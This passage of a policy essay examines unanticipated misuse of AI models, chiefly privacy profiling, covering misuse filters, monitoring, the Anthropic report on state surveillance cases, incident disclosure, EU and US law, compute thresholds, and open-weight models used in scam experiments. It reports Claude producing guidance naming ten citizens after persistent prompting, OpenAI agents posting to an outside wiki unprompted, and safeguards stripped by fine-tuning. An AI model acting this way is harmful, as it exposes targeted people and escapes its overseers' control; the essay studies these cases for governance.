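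Users can also get past a refusal by persisting. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the state's term for suppressing unrest. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named 10 private citizens as targets for control.

Better filters would catch some of these requests. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared five specialised filters with six general-purpose models that were simply asked whether a request was harmful. They used 990 plainly worded requests, some harmless and some harmful, and more than 5,000 versions that used codes, invented stories or other jailbreaks. All six general-purpose models scored higher overall than every filter, though the weakest only narrowly beat the best filter.

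The table shows how often each system recognised plainly worded harmful requests about privacy, and how often it wrongly flagged harmless requests of any kind.

| System | Type | Harmful privacy requests detected | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General model | 100% | 1.5% |
| Mistral Large | General model | 83% | 10.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 80% | 6.2% |
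| Grok 2 | General model | 73% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | General model | 67% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General model | 67% | 11.5% |
| NeMo | Filter | 93% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Filter | 53% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | Filter | 13% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | Filter | 10% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | Filter | 3% | 0.0% |

NeMo, the only filter that did well on privacy, is built on GPT-3.5, a general model. The privacy figures seem to come from only about 30 requests, so small differences between systems mean little.

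Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that a system needs general ability to detect a wide range of misuse. This is encouraging for unanticipated misuse, because a filter trained only to recognise known attacks is likely to miss a new one. But they tested single text requests, so their results don't cover an attack spread over several conversations. They also had no access to the large AI companies' internal monitoring systems, and the models they tested are now old.

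The models often answered requests that they themselves classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this up to 30% of the time and Mistral Large more than half the time. A developer could prevent some of these failures with little extra computation by having the model check whether each request is harmful before answering it.

Even a very good filter would raise mostly false alarms about rare misuse. If a service received 10 million requests a day, and 100 of them came from people trying to find a stranger's home, a filter that matched GPT-4's figures in the table would flag all 100. It would also flag about 150,000 innocent requests, so only about one flag in 1,500 would be correct.

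Some of those innocent requests would come from journalists. A reporter who traces the owner of a shell company, or works out where someone filmed an air strike, needs much the same help as a stalker. If the model refuses, a large newspaper can pay an investigator, but a freelancer may have to drop the story or switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic has tried to solve a similar problem in security with its Cyber Verification Program, which lets professionals do legitimate work, such as testing a company's defences, without some of the usual safeguards. A scheme like this for journalists would be harder to run. An exiled reporter may have no employer to vouch for her, and may not want to give an AI company both proof of her identity and a record of whom she is investigating. A government could also present its surveillance staff as researchers.

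A developer can sometimes limit the scale of a task without refusing it. If a service let each account investigate five private people a month, most journalists could still work, but someone who wanted 10,000 dossiers in a month would need 2,000 accounts. The limit would not stop someone from investigating a single person, such as a former partner.

### Monitoring how people use the model

Monitoring can detect patterns that no single request reveals. Typically, software scores conversations for signs of misuse and groups similar ones, then staff investigate the groups that look most worrying.

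OpenAI has used a related method to look for misbehaviour by its own models. Where users' settings allow it, AI judges read past conversations and pick out those in which the user's mood got worse. They then assess whether ChatGPT might have caused the change, and the system groups the results by theme. This can uncover problems that nobody had listed. It would not work as well for misuse, because a stalker who has just obtained an address is likely to be pleased, and his victim isn't in the conversation.

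To detect misuse, a developer could look for suspicious combinations of tasks. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) are researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that studies digital threats to civil society. Their article for the website Just Security, *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, responds to the cases that Anthropic published in September. They suggest flagging accounts that combine social media monitoring, geolocation, guesses about political views and searches for personal vulnerabilities. Each can be innocent, but together they may point to a government pursuing its critics. A keyword filter would miss an operator who avoided obvious words.

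The main advantage of monitoring over testing is that it shows the developer real misuse, which testers have to imagine. A large service has stalkers among its users, for example, and the developer can see what they ask for, how often they succeed and which harmless-looking tools they combine.

But monitoring can fail without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic detector). The gap affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, which it watches much more closely than profiling. A developer should therefore keep running known examples of misuse through its monitoring to check that it still works.

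Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. A developer has to analyse the conversations of many people, who may be asking about an illness, a divorce or a confidential source, to find the few who are profiling strangers. Hackers might steal the records and governments might demand them. A false alarm could make someone lose their account, or lead to a police visit if the developer tells the authorities.

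A developer can reduce these risks by letting software do most of the reading, showing staff only grouped summaries until there is good evidence of abuse, and deleting records quickly, but quick deletion makes it harder to recognise an operation that lasts for months. Monitoring seems easiest to justify for accounts that process information about hundreds of people, and hardest if it means searching everyone's private conversations for signs of jealousy.

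### What Anthropic caught in 2026

Anthropic's September report provides some of the best public evidence of real abuse. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another).

In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and can produce a dossier on any phone number. The consultant designed it to get around a law that requires a court order for some of these records. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not affect the finished platform, which runs on local models.

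In China, a religious affairs intelligence unit that once needed many teams of analysts shrank to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhist groups, Falun Gong followers and private citizens. The unit used templates to request each target's scandals and anything else that could serve as leverage.

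Another Chinese operation tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters. It used Claude to look for people with money troubles or with relatives still in Xinjiang, the region of China where most Uyghurs live. The operator did not speak Arabic, so Claude wrote messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in.

These governments mostly pursued the same groups as before. They used Claude in place of programmers, translators and analysts, much as Paleka and colleagues' agent replaced private investigators.

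Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. The people responsible used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Tighter controls on the strongest models may partly explain this, but the surveillance cases suggest that a government doesn't need the best model to profile its critics. Restricting only the strongest model, as Anthropic did with Glasswing, would probably have prevented none of this surveillance.

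The report includes only cases that Anthropic noticed and decided to publish, and the company says they are not typical. The report's summary of the culprits lists state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals, but not stalkers or abusive partners. Their absence from the list doesn't mean that they are rare among Anthropic's users, because someone looking for one victim leaves far less evidence than an office that produces thousands of dossiers.

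### Warning the people in the dossiers

Pundyk and colleagues welcomed the detail in Anthropic's report because earlier warnings about AI and repression had few concrete cases behind them. They want AI companies to treat transnational repression (a government's efforts to silence its critics abroad) as a separate kind of threat. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a summary of their commentary, also lists their reservations: the cases come from one company over a short period, some of the attributions are uncertain, and nothing in the report shows that the surveillance led to physical attacks.

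Pundyk and colleagues also recommend that companies warn the targets. Google and Apple already notify users they believe state-backed attackers have targeted. An AI company can't simply copy this, because the targets may never have used its products. Pundyk and colleagues therefore suggest warning whole communities, in languages and formats their members can understand.

A general warning is easy to send, but recipients may struggle to act on it. In earlier interviews, the researchers found that digital threats from governments make people afraid and isolated, and lead some to censor themselves or give up their activism. A vague warning could have the same effects. Anthropic may sometimes be able to send a more specific one, since Claude's answer in the Chinese case named 10 people. But a message from a foreign AI company could put someone inside China in more danger. An organisation that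 exiles already trust could deliver a specific warning to them and help them respond.

Pundyk and colleagues also ask companies to preserve evidence of repression, which conflicts with deleting users' records quickly. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the records of accounts banned for serious abuse and delete other users' records on the usual schedule. As of November 8, the summary had found no public response to the commentary from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI.

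### Reporting newly discovered misuse

In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a plan for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models misbehave. It included six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, write that OpenAI was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

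OpenAI had promised such a framework after outsiders exposed an incident it had not disclosed. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, and OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had been writing to outside websites.

The framework does not cover misuse in which the model does what its user asked. The closest equivalent for that is a threat report. Anthropic published three in 2025 before the one in September 2026, and OpenAI publishes them too. They describe particular operations, often long after the company has stopped them. An operation that Anthropic disrupted in January 2026 would have appeared in a report about eight months later. That is too slow if a new model has suddenly made some kind of misuse easier, since other developers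 and potential victims would want to know within weeks.

A report on a newly discovered misuse could name the ability, the models that have it, how accurate and cheap they are, and what the developer has done about it. Publishing this might suggest the misuse to attackers. Security researchers face the same problem with software flaws, and usually wait up to 90 days before publishing to allow time for a fix. A shorter delay would make sense for AI models, and the developer could use it to add safeguards and warn its competitors privately. Developers already exchange some information of this kind. For example, Anthropic found a network of fake political posts in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI. If users are already showing off the ability on social media, as they did with o3, there is little reason to wait.

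Pundyk and colleagues suspect that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI encounter operations similar to those Anthropic found, but say outsiders cannot assess this without standardised reporting. Standard reports would help, but the number of cases would be a poor way to compare companies, because a company that looks harder will find more.

Outsiders also need somewhere to report what they discover. Both Li and Staab's team reported their results to the companies concerned, and Anthropic told Li that its redaction had only been a courtesy. An address for reports is of little use unless someone at the company is responsible for deciding what to do about problems that are not strictly faults.

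Bounties have the same limitation. According to *Guide AI Behavior and Report Agentic Vulnerabilities With OpenAI Initiatives* (shreyanssoni.vercel.app, 2026), OpenAI runs a Safety Bug Bounty for risks from AI agents. Anthropic pays people who get past its biological weapons filters. Someone who shows that a model will compile an accurate dossier on a private person may not have found a bug, and so may earn nothing.

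A developer could instead reward anyone who demonstrates a serious harmful use that its system card does not mention. It would have to require participants to test only on consenting volunteers, and promise not to ban them for breaking its usage policy, because its monitoring system could easily mistake a test of whether a model can profile people for real profiling.

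## What do existing and proposed laws require?

The EU's AI Act can require developers to look for threats to privacy, but it largely lets them decide which threats are serious enough. The state laws in California and New York, and the July version of the main US federal bill, cover only disasters with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Data protection law applies to many people who profile strangers, but probably not to a jealous former partner working alone.

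How well a law addresses unanticipated misuse depends mostly on whether developers must look for risks beyond a fixed list, whether they must keep looking after release, and what happens when someone finds a new misuse.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts special duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly frontier models. Its definition of systemic risk includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Fundamental rights in EU law include privacy and the protection of personal data. Developers must evaluate systemic risks, act to reduce them and report serious incidents (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

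A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Developers that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also search for other systemic risks, and their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

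The developer still has a lot of discretion because it makes the first assessment of whether a risk is systemic. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale. A developer could argue that its new model doesn't create a systemic risk because older models can already locate photographs or compile dossiers. This argument is weak if the new model does the same work for a tenth of the price.

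After release, developers that follow the Code must monitor their models and report serious incidents. They have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. There is no minimum number of victims, so a developer might have to report harm to one person, but it may never learn of that harm. For example, someone who uses a model to find a victim's address is unlikely to tell the developer about the stalking that followed.

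The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a risk, which may give outside researchers a way to raise concerns that a developer ignores.

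### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own ways of managing risk, while government bodies check their claims. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus that developers should be required to publish and follow safety frameworks.

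Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
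- evade the control of its developer or user.

Only the first clearly covers a person who deliberately uses a model to harm others. If a criminal closely directs a model throughout a cyberattack, the attack may fall outside the definition no matter how much damage it does.

California's *SB 53* requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year and publish a new report when they release a substantially changed model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Members of the public can report incidents too. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, so other developers and potential victims might not learn of a new danger that one developer has reported. The exemption protects sensitive details, but it is awkward if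 the danger is a simple technique that customers have already discovered.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The amended text from the New York State Senate and a bill in the Illinois General Assembly use the same words about foreseeable risk, 50 people, $1 billion and a single incident.

### The federal bills

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law.

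The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a U.S. House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Its definition of catastrophic risk resembles California's but also covers help with cyber weapons. Large developers would publish a safety framework, review it every year and pay for an annual outside audit. For the largest developers, licensed organisations would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. An organisation could lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, so it would have a reason to update its tests.

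The July bill would also make developers decide whether a new feature requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Adding image search to a chatbot, for example, could require one, but only if the developer thought the feature might contribute to a catastrophe.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier discussion draft did not require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. The July bill restored that requirement.

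Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls her version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Her bill also leaves stronger state laws in place. The July version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported it.

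Senator Adam Schiff announced the second proposal, the MONITOR Act, on December 3, as Targeted News Service reported. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The requirement could stop a dangerous release, but only if somebody thinks to test for the danger. An official who checks only for help with weapons and cyberattacks could approve a model that is very good at finding people.

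The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, which officials could presumably extend when they learned of a new misuse.

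The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This would help someone whose computer an agent broke into without being asked, but it might not help someone whose address an agent found at a user's request, since the user intended that action.

Most of the SAFE draft would take effect 18 months after becoming law, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its duties would begin in July 2028. For comparison, the release of o3 came 12 months before Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview.

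| Law or bill | Must look beyond a fixed list? | Must keep looking after release? | What happens when someone finds a new misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, for systemic risks | Yes, by monitoring the model | Report within 2 to 15 days if it causes a serious incident; the Commission can require changes |
| SB 53 (California) | No | Only partly, through yearly reviews and reports on major changes | Report within 15 days if it causes a critical safety incident |
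| RAISE Act (New York) | No | Much as in California | Report within 72 hours if it causes a critical safety incident |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | No | Only partly, through yearly reviews and audits | The government could suspend a model that posed a catastrophic risk |

### Why large numbers of victims may not be enough

Suppose a government agency uses an AI agent to compile dossiers on 10,000 critics, and the police then arrest 200 of them and seriously injure 60. That exceeds the California definition's threshold of 50 serious injuries, but the case would probably still fall outside the definition.

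The agency's lawyers could argue that 60 beatings on different days are 60 separate incidents. The model did not help with a weapon or evade anyone's control, and officials supervised its work. The July U.S. House bill also excludes information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". A dossier compiled from public pages might fit this exclusion, but the lawyers would have more trouble applying it to facts the agent inferred, such as an affair that no page mentioned.

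Most profiling causes less visible harm. A woman may move house because a former partner has found her, or a man may lose his job over an old post he wrote under a pseudonym. Even if 100,000 people each lost $20,000 this way, the total of $2 billion would not count, because the losses would come from thousands of unconnected incidents and most would not be property damage.

Legislators limited these rules to disasters because narrow rules are easier to pass and enforce, and because other laws already cover stalking, fraud and harassment. But those other laws mostly punish the person who did the harm, and don't require a developer to check whether its next model will make those crimes easier to commit.

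### What makes a risk foreseeable?

Legal duties limited to "foreseeable" risks probably still cover some misuse that developers failed to anticipate. Courts usually ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected, so a risk can be foreseeable even if the developer didn't foresee it. In negligence cases, courts also tend to require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened.

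Published warnings about a misuse make it harder for a developer to argue that it was unforeseeable. OpenAI would have had difficulty making that argument about the use of o3 to locate people, because its 2023 report on GPT-4V described the same danger. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would have similar difficulty with the profiling of pseudonymous writers, because Staab and colleagues warned all four companies about it that year.

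A law based on foreseeable risk therefore works better for uses that a developer overlooked or dismissed than for abilities that nobody knew about. It can still require a developer to search for unknown abilities, because a reasonable developer knows that new models tend to have them.

### The ban on nudification apps

Legislators can also wait for a misuse to appear and then ban it. The EU has done this with "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude image.

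| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | An app called DeepNude becomes widely known, and its creator withdraws it within days |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes changes to the AI Act, without a ban on such apps |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Users of xAI's Grok make large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children |
| July 27, 2026 | The amended Act, now with a ban, enters into force |
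| December 2, 2026 | The ban starts to apply |

The last two dates come from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) and the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The ban applied about 11 months after the Grok images caused an outcry, which was quick by EU standards, but nearly seven and a half years after DeepNude. Open-weight image models downloaded in the meantime will keep working, whatever the law now requires of companies.

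This misuse was also unusually easy to ban. Legislators could describe it in a sentence, and hardly anyone has a good reason to make a fake nude of a stranger without consent. A ban on profiling would have to distinguish stalkers from people with good reasons to look someone up. Legislators could instead ban particular products, such as an app advertised for tracking a former partner, but a general chatbot that isn't advertised for this could do the same thing.

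### Does data protection law cover public information?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person even if it is public. Someone who compiles dossiers needs a legal basis, usually a "legitimate interest", which he has to weigh against the interests of the person in the dossier. He must also tell that person within a month that he has the information, though there are exceptions.

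Stricter rules apply to information about health, politics, religion and sex life. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they also protect information that reveals such facts only indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required officials to declare their partners' names for publication online, which could let readers infer an official's sexual orientation. The ruling probably also covers inferences made by an AI agent. In Paleka and colleagues' study, an agent inferred a volunteer's affair from two timelines. The volunteer would have a good argument that this inference was protected, even if the timelines were not.

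Regulators have applied the GDPR to profiling from public sources. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photos from the web so that its customers could identify people by their faces. Authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. But European regulators have struggled to collect the fines because Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that the GDPR applies to it, and they would find it even harder to enforce the law against an anonymous blackmailer.

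The GDPR doesn't apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". This exemption covers address books and family photographs, but a jealous man could claim that it also covers his dossier on a former partner.

Two Court of Justice decisions suggest limits to that claim. In 2003, the court ruled that the exemption did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who had posted information about her colleagues on a public website. In 2014, it ruled that a man's use of a home security camera was not purely personal because the camera also filmed the street. A man who posts his dossier online is therefore outside the exemption. If he keeps it to himself, it is less clear whether the exemption applies, although collecting information about someone outside his household looks more like filming the street than keeping an address book.

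This uncertainty also affects reporting under the AI Act. If a private dossier is exempt from the GDPR, the man may not have breached any data protection duty by making it, and the developer may have no incident of that kind to report. According to the GDPR's introductory notes, the law still applies to companies that provide the means for personal or household processing. Nobody has settled what this requires of an AI company whose customer uses a general chatbot to investigate someone.

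US state laws offer less protection against the use of public information. California's main privacy law excludes information from government records, information that a business reasonably believes someone has lawfully made public, and information that has appeared in widely distributed media. Virginia and many other states have similar exclusions. These laws apply only to businesses above a certain size, so they don't cover a person investigating a neighbour.

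Inferences may receive more protection. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that an inference a business draws about someone can be personal information even if it comes from public sources. A Californian could ask a large data broker what it has inferred about her, though she would first have to know which broker to ask. US courts sometimes recognise practical obscurity, the privacy that public information has when it is hard to find or compile, but these state laws mostly classify each piece of information separately as public or private.

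### Why limits on training compute miss longer reasoning

Frontier AI laws often use training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, to decide which models to cover. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 and the July FRONTIER bill set the threshold at 10²⁶.

When lawmakers chose these training-compute thresholds, larger training runs were the main way to make better models. Reasoning models can also produce better answers by using more compute for each one. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, and one that includes a million tokens of reasoning takes about 2 × 10¹⁷. The longer answer may solve a much harder problem, but the model's legal status stays the same because it depends on training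 compute.

DeepSeek's models are a real example. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion parameters active at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token, which gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is a third of the EU's threshold and about 3% of California's. DeepSeek-R1 is V3 with comparatively little extra training to teach it to reason, but it did far better than V3 on Sinha and colleagues' addition test. A very large gain in reliability therefore happened entirely below both thresholds.

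OpenAI's early reasoning models showed the same problem. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that o3-mini matched the full-size o1 at mathematics and coding only a few months later, and was unlikely to have crossed the 10²⁶ training-compute threshold.

Regulators could count more of the computing. The July FRONTIER bill includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which covers part of the computing used to teach a model to reason but not the computing used when customers run it. Deciding what to count is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether a developer should include computing used to generate artificial training data or to run an experiment that did not improve the model.

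The July bill would let officials raise the threshold to spare companies as computing became cheaper, but not lower it to cover smaller models if those became more dangerous. The EU is more flexible, because the Commission can decide that a model below its threshold of 10²⁵ operations is as capable as those above it. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more than this flexibility suggests, since regulators with few staff need a simple way to decide which models to examine.

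Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend a large amount on AI research or computing. This would cover a large developer's small models as well as its large ones, and the developer could not avoid regulation by finding a cheaper way to train. It would not cover a small company that built a profiling agent on another company's open-weight model. The most advanced models probably exceed the compute thresholds, so for privacy the main gap in those thresholds is smaller models that can reason for a long time and search the web.

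### The case against broad duties

A law could require developers to take reasonable care against any serious misuse, including kinds the law does not list. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was a narrower version of this. It would have required reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and would have let the attorney general sue developers that failed (Ball and Ramakrishnan). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the later shift in state bills from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

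According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were considering a draft bill in September 2026 that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws.

Critics worry about the cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that rules covering too many companies would distract regulators from the worst dangers and make it harder for the rest of the economy to use AI. This is a good reason to exempt small developers but a weak one for exempting large developers. The July FRONTIER bill's duties for large developers apply to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. Even if a privacy test cost $1 million, including staff and volunteers, that would be at most 0.1% of such a company's spending.

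A duty to prevent "any serious misuse" is also vague. A developer could not know when it had done enough, and might respond with a list of several hundred harms that nobody reads, or with refusals that mostly inconvenience journalists. American courts have long dealt with similar vagueness in negligence law. One well-known test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, is that someone should take a precaution if:

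B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a $1 million privacy test would lead to safeguards that spare 100 people an average loss of $50,000. The expected benefit is $5 million, so the developer should run the test. This calculation adds up small harms to many people, but the definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not.

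But the test is unusable when nobody can estimate P or L. A developer that has never thought of a misuse can't estimate either, and a court that estimates them afterwards may treat the harm as more obvious than it was. Ziosi describes a related dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench a bad policy if they act too early and leave people unprotected if they wait for evidence.

Legislators could avoid much of this by requiring developers to look for new misuses without specifying what they must find. A developer might have to run open-ended tests before each major release, publish how it ran them, monitor use, and test again within a fixed period after learning of a new misuse. An inspector could check whether the developer had done these things without deciding whether it should have foreseen a particular crime. The EU's Code already contains some of these duties.

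It would be unfair to make a developer pay for harm that nobody could have expected. Liability that begins only when the developer learns of a misuse would avoid this, but would also reward developers for not looking. A court could deal with deliberate ignorance by asking what the developer should have known. Legislators could also exempt a developer from penalties for missing a new misuse if it ran the required tests, reports the misuse promptly and acts on what it found. Some companies would probably do the minimum to qualify, so regulators would need enough expertise to recognise a test designed to find nothing.

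## What can be done once the capability is widely available?

Once anyone can download a model with a harmful ability, developers and governments can no longer control who has it. They can still make the harm harder to carry out, less likely to succeed, or easier to recover from. This works reasonably well for software flaws and some kinds of fraud, but less well for privacy, because much of what an attacker needs is already online.

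### How much time release controls buy

When a developer restricts a strong model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the capability stays scarce only until another company releases an open-weight model that is about as good. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. The gap on its general capability index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

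The lag depends on what researchers measure. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Some developers may have trained their models to do well on the public questions, so the longer figure is probably a better guide to tasks developers haven't prepared for. For cyberattacks, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months as of October 2026. AISI estimated 4 to 7 months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

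o3, which surprised people in April 2025 by working out where photographs were taken, scores 147 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, scores 148. These scores suggest that a model of similar general ability was free to download within about nine months, although the index doesn't measure skill at locating photographs. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year, so an attacker may not need to rent a large computer.

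Someone with an open model's weights can remove its safeguards by training it on examples of obedient answers until it stops refusing. They can also run it on their own machine, where the developer's filters and monitoring don't apply.

*You can't patch yesterday's AI* (Mcmurchie, 2026) points out that later safety work may not be able to undo the spread of abilities already released. The danger an old model poses depends on whether its targets remain vulnerable. An attack on a browser stops working once users install the patch, but help with a biological weapon could be as deadly in 2035 as it is today. A model that can identify the author of an anonymous ten-year-old post will be able to do so as long as a copy of the post exists.

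### Which models will scammers use?

In a romance scam, a criminal pretends to fall in love with someone online and then asks for money. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from centres where they force trafficked people to hold the conversations. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) examined whether AI agents could do the same work for less.

Francis and colleagues built an artificial dating site, social network and email service, and gave 19 models 10 attempts each. An attempt succeeded if the agent emailed the target to request a bank transfer and included payment details. EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) reports that all 21 successes came from open models. The frontier models' safeguards held, and very small models were not capable enough. But mid-sized open models could complete the task, at an average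 cost of about $0.20 per successful run. The researchers concluded that such models could cut the cost of a romance scam by more than 90%.

The researchers had programmed the artificial targets to comply, so the test shows that a model can carry out the steps, not that it can win anyone's trust. The $0.20 figure also leaves out failed attempts and a scammer's other expenses. On the other hand, the researchers did not try jailbreaks or tailor their prompts to each model, and a criminal probably would.

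Some evidence suggests that agents can deceive real people. Lermen and colleagues cite a study by Heiding and colleagues in which agents collected public information about their targets and wrote personalised phishing emails. People clicked on the links in these emails about as often as on links in emails written by human experts.

A 90% saving on labour would make it profitable for scammers to pursue people who were previously too sceptical to be worth the effort. Suppose, with invented figures, that each target costs a scammer $50 in labour and each success brings in $2,000. He breaks even if one target in 40 pays. If the cost falls to $5, he needs only one in 400.

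Safeguards do not block every scam. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) describes a test of ten hosted models, which run on a company's computers. Without using a jailbreak, the researchers told each model to play a seller who offers a free item online and asks the buyer to pay for delivery first. Eight of the ten complied in almost every conversation, and the experiment cost at most $18. The same models played the buyers, who paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, usually by the third turn. Because the buyers were models, the payment rate shows little about how people would respond.

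The models may have treated the two scams differently because a request for delivery money looks like ordinary trade, while a romance scam requires many obvious lies. Criminals will probably use whichever cheap models are capable enough and don't refuse. For long frauds, these are now mid-sized open models, and for simple ones they include many hosted models. As open models improve, they will become good enough for more kinds of crime, even if no criminal ever bypasses a frontier model's safeguards.

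### Using the delay to adapt

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that controlling which models exist and who has them becomes less practical as more developers can build them. It proposes that society also reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread, through measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. To counter romance scams, for example, a dating site could check that new members are real people, a bank could delay a first large payment to a stranger, and a refund scheme could compensate victims.

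Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the first model with a dangerous ability is expensive to build, but others soon reach the same level for less. She calls the time before the ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". She thinks governments should use it to prepare, because trying to prevent the spread altogether would be unrealistic and would require too much control over people's use of computers.

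Project Glasswing used such a buffer to repair software. But repairs can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that an open model, GLM-5.3, had produced working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Software companies therefore have to get repairs to users quickly.

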